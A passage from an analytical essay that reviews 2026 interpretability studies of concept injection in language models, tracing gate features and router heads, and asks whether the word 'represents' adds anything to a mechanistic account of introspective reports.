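Xie then rebuilt the agents so that their decisions depended on the modules, for example by feeding the forecasts into the part that chose actions. In a harder environment, the rebuilt agents ate 1.08 items per death, against 0.90 for the first design. Agents with no modules ate 1.03, and the plain network of similar size ate 1.18. The simplest explanation is that the first design hurt performance somewhat and the second removed that harm. Xie notes that feeding the same quantity of random numbers into the decision would be a useful further control. If forecasts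 helped and random numbers did not, the agents would show, for the first time, a benefit that a self-model could explain.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a network learns to predict the consequences of altering parts of its own structure. It could not make these predictions just by copying its current activations, and a prediction could be clearly wrong. However, the network may have only memorised which parts matter most. The claim that it represents itself would be stronger if its predictions held for new combinations of changes and it used them, for instance to compensate for damage before its performance fell.

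The 2006 robot has the strongest case under Gładziejewski's four conditions for structural representation, although its body model was a simulation program rather than a state of a neural network.

| Case | Structure matches the target | Success depends on the match | Works without the target acting on it | System can detect errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Currently acting" in a hidden state | Only as an on-off switch does | Not shown | No, the current input sustains it | No |
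| "Recently acted", with the action trace | Only as a thermometer does | Not shown | Partly, since the trace outlasts the action | No |
| Body model of the 2006 robot | Yes, limb by limb | Very probably | Yes, when planning | Yes, from unexpected sensor readings |
| Stable neurons in a robot's controller | Nobody has specified a match | Damage matters, but no match to test | Unknown | Not shown |
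| Hard-wired display of attention | Yes, position by position | Probably, but shifting the display would test it | No, the spotlight's position sets it | No |
| Movable square | Loosely | Yes, if its target is attention and not the ball | Partly, since the agent moves it | Not shown |
| Outputs that predict current activations | Yes, when accurate | No, the benefit remains without them | No | Only during training |
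| Forecasts of future hidden states | Yes, when accurate | No benefit over the controls | Yes, the future state does not exist yet | Yes, but with no clear benefit |

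## Judging transformer circuits that report changes to their own activations

Arguments about concept injection often rely on guesses about the mechanism, such as a feature that responds to large activations and makes the answer "yes" more likely. Researchers have now traced parts of the mechanism in open models. This makes the job description challenge harder to meet, because anyone who calls the mechanism a self-representation has to say what that label explains that the traced circuit doesn't.

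### From an injected concept to the answer "Yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), mainly studies Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. The team, which included Lindsey, injected 500 concepts at layer 37, one at a time, and asked Lindsey's question about injected thoughts 100 times for each. The model reported an injection on about 38% of trials. The rate was 100% for garlic, 97% for trees and zero for 63 of the concepts, including silk, mirrors and irony.

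Each prompt includes a trial number. With the numbers the team used, 1 to 10, the model never reported an injection when there was none. But text alone can produce such a report, since the words "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report a thought about apples that nobody had injected.

The ability to tell trials with an injection from trials without one appeared late in training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported injections on about 42% of trials whether or not there was one. To find out which stage mattered, Macar and colleagues used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published a version from each stage. After training on example replies, OLMo reported injections less often when there was one than when there wasn't. The next stage was preference training, which makes the preferred reply in a pair more probable relative to the other. After that stage, OLMo reported injections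 9.8 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't.

The team's own preference training, with 5,000 pairs, produced a gap of 14.4 points. The gap fell to 0.6 points when they chose the preferred reply in each pair at random. The subject of the pairs mattered much less, since even pairs about mathematics alone gave a gap of 7.8 points. Removing a model's trained tendency to refuse requests also made it report more injections, with a small rise in false alarms.

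One simple explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point partly in a direction that favours "yes". To test this, the team found the direction d, of length 1, that leads from the average of the rarely detected concepts to the average of the often detected ones. They split each concept vector v into a part along that direction and a remainder r:

v = (v·d)d + r

They then replaced one of the two parts with the same part of a concept from the other group. The table gives the resulting detection rates.

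| Concept | Original vector | Part along d replaced | Remainder replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The part along the direction d and the remainder matter about equally. If only d mattered, replacing the part along it would have reversed the two rates, and replacing the remainder would have done nothing.

A second test used the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, and its reverse, B − A. Suppose the model reports an injection v whenever w·v is above some threshold t, for a fixed direction w. The model reports nothing when v is zero, so t can't be negative. But

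w·(B − A) = −w·(A − B)

so at most one of the two can be above t. Yet among 1,000 pairs of often detected concepts, both orders led to reports in 23.3% of pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected concepts. No single direction could produce that result. The length of the vectors doesn't explain detection either, since the model noticed longer concept vectors slightly less often.

To see what happens between the injection and the answer, the team used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that use many features, each active on only some texts, to approximate part of a layer. They found two important groups of features. "Evidence carriers", which are most common just after the injection layer, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to a topic, such as geology when the injected concept is granite, and others to interjections and informal phrases.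 "Gates", in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and the evidence carriers suppress them.

A simplified formula shows how this can work. Let eₖ be the activity of carrier k, cₖ the strength with which it suppresses a gate, and b the gate's activity without an injection. The gate's activity is then

g = max(0, b − Σₖ cₖeₖ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 10 and that the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" is 6 − g. Without an injection, g equals b, so the difference is −4 and the probability of "Yes" is about 2%. If an injection activates carriers that lower g by 3, the probability rises to 27%. If they lower it by 8, the probability rises to 98%. Opposite injections can both lead to "Yes" because each can activate different carriers.

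Interventions support this account. When Macar and colleagues reset fewer than 200 gates to their activity without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their injected activity in runs without an injection, the model reported an injection on up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the injection's effect on the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. No small group of carriers was essential, and the team had to reset about 441,000 of them to reduce detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. The 200 features that most favour "Yes" had no measurable effect.

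### What "represents" adds to the account of the gates

The circuit can be described briefly without the word "represents". An added vector excites features in the following layers, those features suppress later "gate" features that favour "No", and "Yes" becomes the more probable answer. Someone who sees self-representation here might add that active gates represent the model's earlier activations as normal and suppressed gates represent them as altered.

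With this addition, some results count as mistakes. If someone injects the concept "silk" and the gates stay active, the gates misrepresent an altered state as normal. A mechanist would say that silk's carriers suppress the gates too little, which explains the failure just as well and also identifies what an engineer would need to change.

The proposed content also fits poorly with what the gates do in ordinary text. The most important gate is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "oh no". Another is active in phrases like "look no further" and "to no avail". These phrases have nothing to do with altered activations. A content that fit all these cases would be something like "the next word is 'no'", which concerns the model's output. In Ward's terms, a gate seems closer to a trigger for one kind of answer than to a representation.

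It isn't clear that the evidence carriers are about the model's own state either. A feature that responds to geology presumably also responds to a paragraph about rocks. This may explain why four of the open models Singh and colleagues tested often mistook a prompt about being obsessed with a concept for an injection, since the prompt might excite many of the same carriers. Recording the gates during such prompts would test this. The idea for the test comes from the traced circuit and doesn't require any claim about self-representation.

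The circuit also has trouble meeting Dretske's requirement that a state be in the system because of what it indicates. Ordinary preference training does not inject concepts, so it can't have favoured the gates for indicating injections. It might have favoured them because they helped the model say "no" at the right moments. A defender could reply that training favoured sensitivity to some broader kind of mismatch, which injections happen to produce. That reply would need evidence that such mismatches occur in ordinary training and that responding to them improved the model's answers.

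### Finding an altered word among ten

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with the model's own components rather than transcoder features, which may not match what the model computes. They gave a model ten labelled words and either added a concept vector to the hidden state of one word or changed nothing. The model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". Zou and colleagues took the allowed option with the highest score at the first output position as its answer, so the model couldn't use its own earlier output as evidence and nobody had to interpret a free-form reply.

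The labels were digits, letters or number words, in their usual order or shuffled. The table gives averages over these six versions, except in the last column. That column comes from a test that used random vectors of the same length, with digits in their usual order as labels. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Correct position, concept injected | Correct "none", nothing injected | Correct position, random vector injected |
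|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 0.0% |

These results are for favourable concepts. The researchers screened the models' English vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately. They also tested a sample of the worst 300 of the 3,000 words that passed a first round of screening. With digits as labels, the models located these words on only 1.7%, 21.0% and 18.3% of trials, in the order of the table.

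Random vectors didn't lead the models to name any position more often than they did when no vector was added, so the length of the added vector can't explain the results. In another control, the researchers left the activations alone and replaced one of the ten words with the concept word or a random word. The models named that position in 0.9% to 11.1% of trials, so an out-of-place word doesn't explain the results either.

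Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to the particular vector injected, not merely to the fact that the activations have changed. This suggests that the mechanism isn't a general anomaly detector, but also that it doesn't represent "this state has been altered", since injecting a random vector would make that equally true.

Random vectors do not always go unnoticed, however. Rubin and colleagues used them in half the trials of their nine-sentence task. OLMo 3 32B chose the right sentence in 89.6% of all trials, so even if it located every concept vector, it must have located at least 79% of the random ones. Among other differences between the two experiments, Rubin and colleagues altered every token of a sentence, whereas Zou and colleagues altered one word and chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts. Small changes can matter a lot, since OLMo's accuracy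 fell to 37.7% when the vector was injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0. It is therefore hard to say which alterations a general claim about "the model's own state" should cover.

To trace the mechanism, Zou and colleagues studied attention heads. An attention head weights each earlier position in the text and passes on a mixture of information from them. They ran the same prompt with and without an injection, then copied the outputs of selected heads from one run into the other.

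They found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers of each model that affect whether it names any position. These are different components from the gate features in Gemma-3-27B. They also found one or two "router heads" in a later layer that help determine which position the model names. The next table shows how often the models wrongly answered "none" after an injection.

| Change to the injected run | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
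|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Gate heads get their outputs from a run without an injection | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| The same, while router heads get theirs from an injected run | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |

After an injection, the router heads give more weight to the token just after the altered word. When the researchers made these heads attend to the token after a different word instead, Qwen named that different word on 63% of trials, Llama on 70% and Gemma on 36%. Gemma still named the altered word on 28%.

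The crossed intervention started from a run with no injection. It replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position used for the router heads on 38–40% of trials and the position used for the gate heads on only 3–5%.

### An alarm panel that behaves in the same way

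The circuit in Zou and colleagues' task can also be described without saying what any state is about. The added vector changes what later layers compute for the altered word and the tokens after it. The gate heads respond to these changes and make the labels more probable relative to "none". The router heads give the most weight to the token after the altered word and make the altered word's label more probable than the other labels.

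A defender can add that the gate heads represent that a state has changed and the router heads represent which one. This claim looks stronger than the corresponding one about Gemma-3-27B's gates because the router heads have ten distinguishable outputs, each leading to a different answer that can be right or wrong. If someone copies their outputs from a run with an injection at position 7 into a run without one, the model may name position 7, as it would if that state had changed.

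A burglar alarm can produce the same results. Suppose a panel has ten lights, one for each door, and a relay that powers the lights when any door opens. If someone holds the relay off, the panel stays dark even though a sensor has selected a light. If someone connects the relay to door 2 and the lights to door 7, opening both doors turns on light 7. The panel represents the doors to the person who reads it, but an engineer can explain how it works without mentioning that person. No part of the transformer obviously reads the router heads in a way that differs from how the panel's wiring responds to its sensors.

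The table compares the two descriptions for the main results from both circuits.

| Result | Without "represents" | With "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B never reports silk | Carriers suppress the gates too little | The gates misrepresent an altered state as normal |
| Gates are active before "look no further" | The gates favour "no" in many settings | The proposed content doesn't fit |
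| Position information alone rarely restores the report | "None" keeps the highest score | One state represents where the change is while another represents that there is none |
| The model names position 7 after the crossed intervention | The router heads favour that label | The router heads misrepresent state 7 as altered |

In the last column, some of these results count as errors and one is puzzling, but the column adds no predictions to those in the middle column. It might add some if the network used relations among the positions, or used the signal offline or for tasks other than the report.

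The positions do compete with one another. If position t has attention score sₜ, its weight is

aₜ = e^(sₜ) / Σᵤ e^(sᵤ)

Suppose a head attends to only ten tokens with equal scores, so each has a weight of 10%. If an injection raises one score by 3, that token's weight becomes e³ / (e³ + 9), or about 69%. This calculation compares the strengths of ten signals, but it does not use the fact that position 6 lies between positions 5 and 7. As with the vervet calls, each signal can lead to the right response without anything using the signals' order.

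The models did worse with shuffled labels. With number words, Gemma's accuracy fell from 82% to 39%. The drop might mean that the network uses the order of the positions, or only that shuffled lists are harder to read. Researchers could check whether wrong answers tend to fall next to the right position. They could also alter two words and ask how many words lie between them, a question the network could not answer by treating each position separately.

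Neither experiment shows the signal working offline, because the altered activations continue to influence computation while the model answers. Macar and colleagues describe a study by Pearson-Vogel and others (2026) that comes closer. It injected a concept into a Qwen model only during the first part of a conversation and asked about it afterwards. The model usually denied noticing anything, although its middle layers carried signs of detection. Adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised the rate of reports from 0.3% to 39.9%. But the model still had access to stored activations that the injection had changed, so this is more like reading a trace than considering something absent. Offline use would be something like predicting how an alteration would affect an answer before anyone made the alteration.

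### Looking for uses besides the report

If a signal represented the model's own state, other processes would probably use it too. To test something close to this, Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to improve the model's reports of injections and added it to the model's activations on every run. The vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts outside the training set and caused no false alarms. If it had worked by strengthening a general monitor, the model should also have improved at other tasks that require self-knowledge.

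The vector hardly changed how well the model recognised false or unsupported statements. When the researchers wrote part of the model's reply themselves, the model detected this on 16.1% of trials with the vector, compared with 36.3% without it. When hints in the prompt changed the model's answers, the vector reduced how often its written reasoning mentioned them, from 37.5% to 21.5% on one set of questions and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another. The vector also made replies about half as long in these tests, which probably accounts for some of the losses. So the results don't rule out a shared monitor, but they show that a model can become much better at reporting injections without becoming better at these other tasks.

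The experiment in which Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's reply is still some of the best evidence that a model uses its earlier activations. But the effect was strongest when the injection came at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for reports of injected thoughts. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the two behaviours use different mechanisms.

The gates may also be linked to hedging. In Gemma-3-27B, the direction that separates concepts the model often detects from those it rarely detects also separates prompts about coding and concrete objects from prompts that involve self-correction and abstract ideas. When the researchers pushed the model along this direction, its replies became more assertive and less cautious. But the direction describes the injected concepts, so this result doesn't show that the gates control hedging.

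Pushing the model along the corresponding direction at layer 45, by which point it has processed the injection, also made its replies express more surprise. This suggests that activity following an injection can affect more than the answer to a question about injected thoughts, at least when researchers amplify that activity.

A monitor might also help a model distinguish an injected concept from what it sees. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested this by showing images to Gemma-3-27B and five other models. Gemma reported 44.7% of injected concepts when shown a plain grey image, but 15.3% when shown a picture of an unrelated object. When they doubled the injection strength with the grey image, Gemma claimed to see the injected object on 51% of trials, up from 22.7%.

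Rewording the prompt led Gemma to make the opposite mistake and report an injected thought for 93% of the pictures when nobody had injected anything. It often named an association, such as "temptation" for an apple. In a separate test of ordinary captioning, injected objects appeared in up to 87% of the captions for photographs that did not contain them. If something in these models marks a concept as injected, the processes that describe images make little use of it.

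The evidence of use is better for a different signal, the model's confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence was a better predictor of when models declined to answer than the alternatives it considered. Steering the models' activations changed how often they declined. Shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of this effect, and changes in the models' policy about when to answer accounted for another 26%. The models could also apply a confidence threshold that the researchers gave them.

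This is close to the role proposed for the state u, which would help a model decide when to hedge. One would still have to check that the signal tracks the model's uncertainty and not just how familiar the question is. Even then, it would support a claim about the model's confidence, not about the gates or the router heads.

### Whether detecting an anomaly is enough

Zou and colleagues see anomaly detection as compatible with introspection. They argue that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, including the one that rules out translating the change directly into an answer. To argue that this criterion is met, they point out that position information from the router heads is not enough to restore reports when the gate heads have their ordinary outputs. The network therefore seems to process information about the change before expressing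 it. They present this as indirect evidence for a metacognitive representation.

The evidence shows that the path from the injection to the answer has more than one part. The path from the signal to the light in the alarm panel also has an extra part, the relay, but that does not mean the panel registers a fact about its own state.

Singh and colleagues ask for a second-order process that experiments can separate from the process it monitors. They compare such a process to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. They treat separability as a testable sign of second-order representation, not as part of its definition, and cite the work on Gemma's gates as a first step towards evidence of separability.

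When Macar and colleagues returned the gates to their ordinary activity, the model lost most of its ability to detect injected concepts but kept much of its ability to name them. If they began its reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, it named the right concept on 46.2% of trials, compared with 57.7% before the gates were changed. The injected information can therefore remain in the model even when the model fails to report it.

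But the gates may belong to the ordinary process of answering questions. Researchers could suppress them while asking control questions whose answer is "no", like those in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. If the model started answering "yes", the gates would seem to be part of a general mechanism for answering "no". If it still answered correctly, the case for a separate monitor would be stronger.

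If a circuit met Zou and colleagues' standard, that would explain why its reports can give a user information about the model's activations that isn't in the text. This information is useful, but the causal path from the activations to the report already explains how the report can provide it. Meeting the critics' standard would help explain why damage to monitoring leaves other abilities intact, and why the same information can guide several kinds of behaviour. These would be better reasons to talk about self-representation, although a sceptic could still try to explain them by correlations and causes alone.

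Researchers could look for them by altering a model's activations halfway through a calculation, without mentioning injections, and allowing but not requiring it to check its work. If the model checked more often when the alteration had suppressed the gates, and restoring the gates' ordinary activity removed the difference, then the gates would do something besides helping to choose between "Yes" and "No". The researchers would still need to vary the difficulty of the calculation, because a harder problem might suppress the gates and lead to more checking even without an alteration.
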